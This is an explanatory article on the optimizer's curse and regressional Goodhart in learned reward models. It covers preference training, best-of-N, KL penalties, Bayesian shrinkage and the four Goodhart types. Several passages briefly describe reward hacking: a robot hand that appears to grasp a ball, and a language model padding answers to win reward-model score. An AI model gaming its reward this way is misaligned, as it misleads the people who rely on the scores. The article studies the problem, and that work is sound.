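# The optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart in learned reward models

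## Reward models and the choice of the highest-scoring action

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each possible output of an AI system to estimate how good it is. Developers of language models use these scores to pick one of several answers, or to train the language model towards high-scoring answers. Either way, the highest-scoring answer is usually worse than its score indicates. This is partly because when someone picks the option with the highest of several imperfect estimates, that estimate is too high on average, whether or not it came from a neural network. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the change that measured best. Writers on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it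 becomes a target, call it regressional Goodhart.

As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out, a person has to check a response carefully to find out how helpful or accurate it is. Nobody can do that for millions of responses, so developers accept an imperfect estimate from a reward model. In much of mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a newer and separate kind of training. Developers use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is good or an explanation is clear.

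### Training on comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score a single answer, so the training data consist of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released a dataset of 64,832 such judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat models. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts (the texts to which the model responds), and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language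 model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. What connects scores to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

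P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the human choice. The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, in which case training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

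Since only differences between scores enter the formula, adding 100 to every score changes no predictions. The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it at the average score of the language model's outputs before optimization. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Saying that a score is 0.8 too high is meaningful only once the scores and the true values are on the same scale.

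### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

In decision theory, an agent chooses among actions. For a language model, an action is a complete answer to a prompt.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to choose by score. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. This does not change the language model, but it can compete with training. In WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, the best of 64 answers beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of commercial chat models often use related techniques.

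Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, over thousands of rounds or more. This is also selection, although no winner is picked from a list of candidates. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and differ by 1 in score, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 55 times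 as likely when β is 0.25. As β shrinks, the model approaches always giving the highest-scoring answer. Real training only approximates this ideal.

The usual measure of drift is KL divergence. For each output drawn from the new model, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original, then averages these logarithms. KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and large when the new model often produces outputs that were rare under the original.

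For best-of-N there is a formula that requires no knowledge of the reward model:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the KL divergence from the ranks of the answers. Each answer's rank, u, is the fraction of the original model's answers that it outscores. For a random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, values near 1 are more common, and the density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers. The factor N contributes log N, and since log u averages −1/N over the selected answers, the factor u^(N−1) contributes −(N − 1)/N. The total is log N − (N − 1)/N, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

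Best-of-N sampling reaches a KL divergence from the original model of 0.64 nats with 4 answers, 3.2 with 64 and 5.9 with 1,000. OpenAI considers this slow growth the method's main limitation. In settings such as summarization, its researchers could typically take reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to get that far.

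Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers state as an exact equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, the probability of selecting the higher-scoring output approaches 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats for N = 64 and keeps rising with N. It is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, which is usually the case unless the answers are very short.

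Stiennon and colleagues penalized drift to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason assumes that the compared answers used to train the reward model came from something like the original language model, because KL divergence measures distance from that model. According to Ouyang and colleagues, most of the compared answers in InstructGPT did. A given number of nats also doesn't mean the same thing for reinforcement learning as for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

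### True value, score and noise

The true value of an action is what it is really worth by the standard that the chooser cares about. The score is the estimate. The noise is whatever remains when one subtracts the true value from the score:

score = true value + noise

If an answer's true value is 1.0 and the reward model gives it a score of 1.4, the noise in the score is 0.4. Many authors call the score a proxy because it stands in for the true value.

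Some of the noise comes from the annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators disagree, work under time pressure, and may favour an answer because it is longer or because it sounds confident, even though it is wrong. Careful management reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Training adds more noise because a model of limited capacity has to generalize from a limited sample of pairs to answers that nobody compared.

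An estimate of an action's value is unbiased if its noise averages zero over repetitions of the whole procedure, with the action fixed in advance. For example, many teams might each hire their own annotators, collect their own comparisons, train their own reward model and score the same answer. The procedure is unbiased for that answer if the average of their scores equals the answer's true value. Rerunning a single trained reward model does not average the noise away, because it normally returns the same score for the same answer each time. Even if the procedure is unbiased for each answer separately, the score of an answer that someone picked because it scored high may still be biased.

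Real reward models are probably not unbiased in even this limited sense. If most annotators overrate long answers, every team's reward model will too, and the average over teams will still be too high. Such an error can be hard to tell from a real preference. In the summarization study, differences in length accounted for about a third of the advantage that the largest model gained from human feedback, but longer summaries may well be better. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. More judgments of the same kind would not have helped, because the judges were approving of the appearance. The mathematical argument nevertheless assumes unbiased scores, because the overestimate appears even under that generous assumption.

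### Prior and posterior mean

How much of a high score one should believe depends on how much the true values vary and how much the noise varies. The standard measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Spread is usually modeled with the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

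Suppose that the true values of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the prior, which describes what the chooser knows about an answer before seeing its score. Suppose also that the noise in the score is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of the true value. An answer that scores 2 could be worth 2 with no noise, or worth 0 with noise of 2. It could also be worth 1 with noise of 1, which is 2.7 times as likely as either of the others because two moderate deviations together are more likely than one large one. Averaging over all the combinations with Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives an expected true value of 1, called the posterior mean. The chance that the answer is worth 2 or more is about 8%.

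For normal distributions, and noise that averages zero, the general rule in Gao and colleagues reduces to this:

posterior mean = prior mean + (score − prior mean) × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

The same score of 2 would justify an expectation of only 0.5 if the noise had variance 3, and 1.6 if it had variance 0.25. Moving a score towards the prior mean is called shrinkage, and the noisier the score, the further it moves.

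The scores in this example can be unbiased even though an answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, because the two statements concern different averages. Scores are unbiased if, when many teams score an answer worth 1, their scores average 1. Someone who chooses by score always faces a different average, taken over the true values of all answers with the same score. For answers that scored 2, that average is 1, because average answers with lucky noise are more numerous than excellent answers with unlucky noise.

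### Three questions for the chooser

The overestimate is the average amount by which the chosen action's score exceeds its true value. It presumably depends on the number of candidates and the amount of noise.

If every candidate's score were too high by the same amount, the best candidate would still score highest. The overestimate would not matter to a developer who only wanted the best answer, but a developer who had promised customers the level of quality the scores indicated would deliver less than promised.

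The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a reward model is more reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. If that is right, limiting drift from those answers should reduce the noise in the scores. But the optimizer would still select the highest of many noisy scores, and it is unclear how much overestimation would remain.

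## Why the highest of several estimates is too high

The optimizer's curse is named after a paper about business decisions, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper considers a decision maker who pays for an estimate of each option's value and then picks the option with the highest estimate. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study, when an analysis thorough enough to find the true values would cost millions. Smith and Winkler proved that this decision maker should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The final outcome also depends on luck after the decision, but good and bad luck average out, so the expected disappointment equals the expected overestimate.

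### A short proof

Suppose a reward model scores several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Call that answer the winner, and call the answer with the highest true value the best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best answer's score, since otherwise it would not have won. The winner's true value is at most the best answer's true value. Subtracting true values from scores gives

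winner's score − winner's true value ≥ best answer's score − best answer's true value

The noise in the winning score is never smaller than the noise in the score of the answer that is actually best. If answer A is worth 1.0 and scores 0.9, while answer B is worth 0.8 and scores 1.3, then B wins with noise of 0.5, compared with −0.1 for A.

If we score the same answers many times, the best answer is the same each time, because true values do not depend on scores. If its score is unbiased, its noise averages zero. The winner's noise is always at least as large as the best answer's, so its average cannot be below zero. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the winner's average noise is zero only if the best answer is certain to win. Otherwise it is positive.

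The proof holds even if the noise is not normal, differs in size between answers, or is correlated across them. Only the best answer's score has to be unbiased. The scores do have to determine the choice, because if the chooser had settled on one answer before seeing any scores, that answer's noise would average zero and there would be no overestimate.

### How fast the overestimate grows

The proof shows that the highest estimate is too high on average, but not by how much. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their scores have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, all of which is overestimate. For a given amount of noise, the overestimate is largest when the true values are equal, because the option with the highest noise value is then always chosen.

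| Number of equally good options | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

These figures are averages of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution. The largest draw lies below x only if all N draws do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw lies below x, the probability for the largest is therefore Φ(x)^N. Its density is N·Φ(x)^(N−1)·φ(x), where φ is the bell curve itself. This is the density N·u^(N−1) that describes the rank of the best of N answers, with the rank converted into standard deviations. The average is

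expected largest noise = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general version of this integral, for any position in the ranking. For the highest of N = 16 estimates, the integral evaluates numerically to 1.77 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the result is proportional to the standard deviation. If the noise in a reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the best-scoring of 16 equally good answers would, on average, look 0.71 better than it is.

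Going from two options to four adds 0.47 to the overestimate, from four to eight adds 0.39, and from eight to 16 adds 0.34. The increases shrink because large deviations quickly become rare under the normal distribution. About one draw in 6 exceeds one standard deviation, one in 44 exceeds two, one in 740 exceeds three and one in 32,000 exceeds four. Getting a draw above three therefore takes about 17 times as many tries as getting one above two, and getting one above four takes another 43 times as many. The average largest of N draws stays below √(2 log N). These results depend on the normal distribution's thin tails, and heavy-tailed noise behaves quite differently.

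The size of the overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. If exactly one estimate is too high each time, the winner's score is always too high by the full amount. For normal noise in which every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

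### Options that differ in quality

Options usually differ in value, which reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler's second example has three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with noise of standard deviation 1. As Δ grows, the best option has the highest estimate more often, and the estimate of an option that always ranks highest is unbiased.

The paper's figures for this case were far off. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction attributing it to an error in their simulation. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old figures.

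| Separation Δ | Overestimate, as published in 2006 | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the overestimate is 0.54, about two and a half times the published figure, even though the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. The overestimate also shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested as the separation grows. At a separation of 2.0, the winning score is still 0.21 too high on average, although the chooser is wrong in only about one case in twelve.

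Subtracting the true value of the best option from the highest score, instead of the true value of the option chosen, reproduces the wrong figures. At a separation of 1.0, the highest score averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1.00, which gives the published 0.22. But the chooser does not always pick the best option, and the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, so the correct figure is 0.54. Of this, 0.22 is the average amount by which the highest score exceeds the value of the best option. The other 0.32 is the average value lost through wrong choices, and is the only part that better choices could recover.

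### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each score with its posterior mean, and the shrinkage formula for normal distributions follows from Bayes' rule. Let the prior have mean m and variance T, let the noise have variance S, and suppose that an answer has scored v. The probability of a true value x is proportional to its probability under the prior times the probability of the score v if x is the truth. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that product is

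−(x − m)² / (2T) − (v − x)² / (2S)

The first term favours true values near the prior mean and the second favours true values near the score. The sum is highest where (x − m)/T = (v − x)/S. Solving for x gives

x = m + (v − m) × T / (T + S)

The product is also a bell curve, so it peaks at its mean, which is the posterior mean. The factor T/(T + S) is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value.

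This also gives the size of the overestimate when true values vary at random. Scores have variance T + S, so the highest of N scores lies above the prior mean by √(T + S) times the figure for N equally good options. A fraction S/(T + S) of that distance is noise, on average. Hence

overestimate = (figure for N equally good options) × S / √(T + S)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, states an equivalent formula and applies it to best-of-N sampling. If T and S are both 1, the highest of 16 scores averages 2.50, but the answer with that score is worth 1.25 on average. The overestimate is therefore 1.25, compared with 1.77 if all 16 answers were equally good.

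In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal tried the correction on a simulated charity evaluator. The charities' true values, in lives saved per million dollars, had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 simulations with 30 charities each, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives, or 25%, close to the 46 lives that the formula gives. The correction factor is 10,000/(10,000 + 2,500) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. After the correction, the top charity's estimate was too low as often as it was too high.

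The overestimate depends on N but the factor T/(T + S) does not, because adding candidates raises the likely top score without changing the expected true value of an answer with a given score. If T and S are both 1, an answer that scores 2.5 has an expected true value of 1.25 whether it was the only candidate or the best of 16. More generally, a posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it stays the same whether someone chose the quantity to estimate in advance or because of the data. The statistician Dawid made this point in 1994, in a passage that Yekutieli quotes in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008).

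When the estimates are posterior means, the expected disappointment is zero. Each option's posterior mean is, by definition, its expected true value given the scores, and the chooser picks an option using only the scores. So for any set of scores, the expected true value of the chosen option equals the posterior mean that the chooser saw. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so also on average.

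Picking the highest of the corrected estimates does not bring the curse back, though a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of the paper, reasonably objected that it should, since the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. The proof of the curse requires the best option's estimate to be unbiased, and posterior means are not unbiased in that sense. When T and S are both 1 and the prior mean is zero, an answer with a true value of 2 gets scores that average 2 but posterior means that average only 1. Posterior means are too low on average for excellent options, and this offsets the selection of lucky ones. Smith and Winkler prefer the corrected estimates because a chooser knows the scores and not the true values.

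Choosing by posterior mean also gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the argument, which it says Smith and Winkler did not spell out. The expected true value under any method of choosing equals the average posterior mean of the option chosen, so no method can beat always taking the highest posterior mean. If every option has the same prior and equally noisy scores, though, the correction multiplies every score's distance from the prior mean by the same factor, so the ranking and the choice stay the same and only the forecast changes. The choice can change if some options have noisier scores than others.

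### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the distribution that the true values come from. With 16 answers and T and S both equal to 1, the winner scores 2.50 and is worth 1.25 on average. A chooser who believes that T is 4 will multiply the score by 0.8 and forecast 2.00, which is 0.75 too high, while one who believes that T is 0.25 will multiply it by 0.2 and forecast 0.50, which is 0.75 too low. If T is right but the prior mean is 1 too high, every forecast is 0.5 too high, whatever the number of candidates.

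As the assumed variance grows, the factor approaches 1 and the chooser ends up using the raw scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains how this fits with the proof, which seems to promise zero disappointment for any prior, however wide. If true values really were spread so widely, the best option would nearly always win and there would be little overestimate to correct. A chooser who adopts a wide prior merely out of ignorance doesn't get this benefit. According to the paper, this is probably the usual case, because people's priors tend to be wider than the real distribution, so some overestimate remains after the correction.

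*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses a similar example from Dawid. A statistician estimates a quantity from one measurement with noise of standard deviation 1, but only when the measurement is positive. If the quantity is zero, the measurements that pass this filter average 0.80. With a very wide prior, the statistician would report them nearly unchanged. That would do little harm if the quantity were large, since almost every measurement would then be positive and the filter would exclude very few.

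The shape of the prior can be wrong too. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied the problem at Meta, where teams test product changes in randomized experiments and launch the ones with good results. In simulations with the right prior, shrinkage removed the bias in the selected results, however strict the selection threshold. Other simulations kept the normal prior but drew the true effects from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces very large effects. In the most extreme cases, the corrected estimates were worse than the raw ones. A normal prior implies that a huge measured effect is mostly luck, but when the true effects are heavy-tailed, such an effect is often real. Shrinkage also did badly when the prior mean was zero and the true effects were much larger.

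According to Mudd and colleagues, the ordinary posterior mean needs no further adjustment if a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that measure well. It does need adjustment if the company tests a single change many times and analyses only the tests that came out well. The same distinction applies to a reward model. If someone scored one answer 16 times with fresh noise, kept only the highest score and corrected it as though it were the only one, the forecast would be 0.88 too high on average with T and S both 1. Using all 16 scores would avoid this, because the 15 lower ones are evidence about the same answer.

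### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

Applying the formula requires values for m, T and S. A hierarchical model treats the prior as unknown and estimates it from the whole set of options. The average score estimates m. The variance of the scores estimates T + S, so if S is known, subtracting it gives an estimate of T. For example, if the scores of 16 answers have a variance of 2 and the noise variance S is known to be 1, then T is about 1 and the factor is about a half. A full hierarchical model also gives m a prior. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, Smith and Winkler's version moves each score towards a weighted average of the general prior mean and the options' average score.

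The other candidates therefore do affect the winner's forecast. Yekutieli recounts an example by Senn in which several drug compounds belong to the same class. The expected effect of the best-looking compound depends on how many others there are and how well they did on average, because those results are evidence about the class. Once the model includes those results, knowing that the compound came first doesn't change its expected effect.

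*SAGE* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for better prompts, applies such a correction to its own results. The measured improvements from successive rounds added up to 29.4%, but each round had kept the candidate with the best measured result. A prior fitted to the measured improvements has a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. Because the measurement noise has a larger standard deviation than the prior, the formula removes more than half of the distance between a winner's measured improvement and 1.02%.

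With few options, the estimate of T is rough. The variance of 16 scores is typically off from the true variance by a third or more in either direction. In the example with T and S both 1, the chooser might well estimate T as 0.3 or 1.7, and the correction factor could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Companies with long records of past experiments can do better. Mudd and colleagues use such records to estimate the prior variance, and they widen the prior for an unusually large result, so that the correction becomes small for very large effects. They compared the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12% less average error than the raw estimates did, and their hybrid method with 21% less. This suggests that a prior estimated from data can be good enough to help, at least where there are many similar experiments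 and the noise is well understood.

Knowing S is the harder part because, as titotal notes, an evaluator sees only estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors, and one score per option is not enough to separate the two. The variation among participants in a randomized experiment shows how noisy the result is, but rerunning a trained reward model gives no such information. If the options' errors are correlated, a correction that treats them as independent will also be too large.

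### Earlier and parallel work

Writers on corporate finance had the basic idea about thirty years before Smith and Winkler. In 1974, Brown published a note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. According to Rasmusen's (1992) summary of this work, estimates for the projects a company adopts will look overoptimistic because the company rejects projects with low estimates. Miller later extended the argument and suggested that managers deliberately lower their estimates. The term "postdecision surprise" comes from the title of Harrison and March's 1984 article on decision making. Meanwhile, economists had been studying the winner's curse in auctions, starting with bids for oil leases.

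The idea matters for explaining failed forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large infrastructure projects tend to cost more and attract less use than planners predicted, and blamed deliberate misrepresentation by the developers. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that the same pattern can arise when every forecast is honest and unbiased, as long as the forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Disappointing results alone therefore don't show that developers misrepresented their forecasts, though they may have done so.

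Rogard, Gelman and Lu reached the same result independently in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2005, published in a journal in 2007). They considered two ways of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. A study picks the method that tested better in each district and then predicts the national average score. The prediction is too high because picking the better result in each district favors the method with luckier results. Adding more districts does not help, since the error has the same sign in each. For the same reason, a developer who picks the best-scoring answer to each of 10,000 prompts cannot remove the overestimate by averaging the winning scores.

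Rogard and colleagues tried two corrections in simulations, a hierarchical model and the bootstrap. The bootstrap simulates the selection on artificial data that resemble the real data, measures the resulting bias and subtracts it. Both corrections reduced the bias by similar amounts. In a July 2026 blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman counted three citations of their paper in almost twenty years. He judged Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two, partly because it made a stronger case that the problem matters. Gelman also remarked that the optimizer's decisions may be the best available, even though the naive estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic.

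## Regressional Goodhart as a type of proxy failure

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to McIntyre (2000), this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets when the authorities try to control the existing ones. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, restated the law more generally in 1997, in the now familiar wording about measures and targets.

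In Goodhart's case, the regularity collapses because banks react to the rule. When a system picks the highest-scoring of 16 fixed answers, the winner's true quality still tends to fall short of its score, even though nothing has reacted to the scoring. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that people were using the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined the four more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

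| Type | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses high noise | A coach recruits by height alone and gets players who are worse than their height suggested |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its highest readings understate the likely damage |
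| Causal | Someone intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal | A teacher raises students' grades by altering them, which teaches the students nothing |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy | In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

Gao and colleagues apply these types to reward models, with answer length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. Strong selection then yields answers so long that more words no longer help, which is an extremal failure. Length might also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, a language model that learned to write longer answers without adding information would be a causal failure.

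For Manheim and Garrabrant, causal failure requires an intervention, and selecting among existing options cannot produce it. By that standard, best-of-N is fairly safe, because the longer answers the original model writes would still tend to be the more informative ones. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can add padding that makes answers longer without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, applying it to selection as well, and expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments.

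### The regression formula

Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy in regressional Goodhart as the goal plus normally distributed noise. The shrinkage formula uses the same model, in which true values have mean m and variance T, and the independent noise has variance S. The expected true value plotted against the score is a straight line with slope T/(T + S), called the regression line. If the noise has a nonzero mean, one subtracts that mean from the score first.

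When T and S are equal, the slope is a half, so on average half of any apparent gain is noise. This holds even without normal distributions, as long as the true value and the noise are independent and have the same distribution. For example, suppose the true value is the roll of one die, the noise is the roll of another, and the score is their total. If the total is 10, the possible rolls are 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4, so the first die averages 5. The score is 3 above its average of 7, while the true value is 1.5 above its average of 3.5. The two dice are interchangeable, so each accounts for half of the surplus on average.

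Because the slope is positive, the expected true value rises with the score, though by less than the score does. Comparing more answers therefore improves the choice on average, even as the overestimate grows. When T and S are both 1 and m is 0, the averages are as follows.

| Answers compared | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
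| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 4 answers to 1,000 more than triples both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen answer. However many answers there are, the chooser gets 71% of what someone who could see the true values would get. That percentage is the correlation between score and true value, which equals the square root of T/(T + S). Under this model, choosing from more answers can waste computing time, but it cannot make the expected result worse.

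If the true value starts to fall while the score is still rising, independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues saw such a fall in their experiments and concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another type of failure was present. They expected extremal failure to be mainly responsible.

### Why the tails come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant give "tails come apart" as another name for the regressional type. The phrase comes from *Why the tails come apart* (2014), where Lewis asks why the players with the fastest tennis serves are very good but not the best in the world. Lewis argues that trade-offs, such as neglecting the rest of the game to develop a very fast serve, are common, but that the pattern would appear without them.

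In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. For every ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are around 500 at three standard deviations. The ten will probably be unremarkable in conscientiousness, but about eleven of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence and two in conscientiousness is richer than someone four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness, so the richest person is probably not the most intelligent. On a scatter plot of wealth against intelligence, the points form a tilted ellipse, and its highest point is not the one furthest to the right.

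Lewis also illustrates how far an outlier regresses, but with a wrong figure. According to the essay, if one factor explains half of the variance in an outcome, a person four standard deviations above average on the factor should be two above average on the outcome. The correct figure is 2.8, which is four times the correlation. The correlation is the square root of the share of variance explained, or 0.71 here. Two standard deviations would be correct if the factor explained a quarter of the variance.

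Even so, the most intelligent people in the toy model are richer on average than any less intelligent group, and Lewis concludes that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The argument assumes that the factors are independent. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) describes cases where success in one field pays for entry to the next, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger used money from bodybuilding to buy property. This can produce people who are extreme in several ways at once.

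### Noise and a relation that changes

Regressional failure resembles an error in interpolation (estimating between observed cases), while extremal failure resembles an error in extrapolation (estimating beyond them). The noise behind regressional failure also affects ordinary answers, so a developer can measure it before applying strong selection. An extremal failure may not appear until selection is strong.

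*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017), Garrabrant's earlier version of the classification, gives an example with no random noise. The score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely. The true value equals the score, except that a score of 1,000 has a true value of zero. The correlation between the two is 0.994, so the proxy looks almost perfect. An option picked at random from the top 100 scores is worth 940.5 on average, one from the top ten is worth 895.5, and the one with the highest score is worth nothing. No amount of testing on scores below 1,000 would reveal this.

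A more realistic example in the same essay starts with a normal distribution of correlated scores and true values and removes every point beyond a certain distance from the centre. As the number of samples grows, the highest-scoring sample at first improves in both score and true value. With enough samples, it lies close to the boundary point with the highest score, where the true value is only average.

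The distinction is less clear for a learned reward model. Suppose that every extra 100 words really improves an answer by 1 point. Many teams each train a reward model on answers of roughly average length, and their estimates of this effect range from 0.9 to 1.1 points, with an average of 1. The resulting errors are at most 0.1 points for an answer 100 words longer than average, but can reach 1 point for an answer 1,000 words longer. The teams' average estimate is right at every length, so these errors are noise, and selecting on them is a regressional failure.

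But a developer has only one of these reward models. If it learned 1.1, it overrates every long answer, and the error grows as selection moves further from the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this extremal failure through "model insufficiency", in which a learned relation is roughly accurate where there were observations and inaccurate elsewhere. They apply the term even when the true relation is the same everywhere. The regressional description also fits, because it concerns many possible reward models rather than the one in use.

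Their other kind of extremal failure, a change of regime, is easier to tell apart from noise. If extra words stopped helping beyond 500, every team would overrate very long answers, and averaging their reward models would not correct the error. More comparisons between answers of ordinary length would narrow the 0.9-to-1.1 range of estimates, but they would not correct the error either. The developer would need judgments of long answers to do that.

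### Whether it is Goodhart's law at all

Garrabrant called the regressional type by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. A chooser who faces only this type should still take the option with the highest proxy value, provided that the expected true value rises with the proxy value. This condition is guaranteed in the normal model when all the proxy values are equally noisy, but it is not guaranteed under some other distributions of noise.

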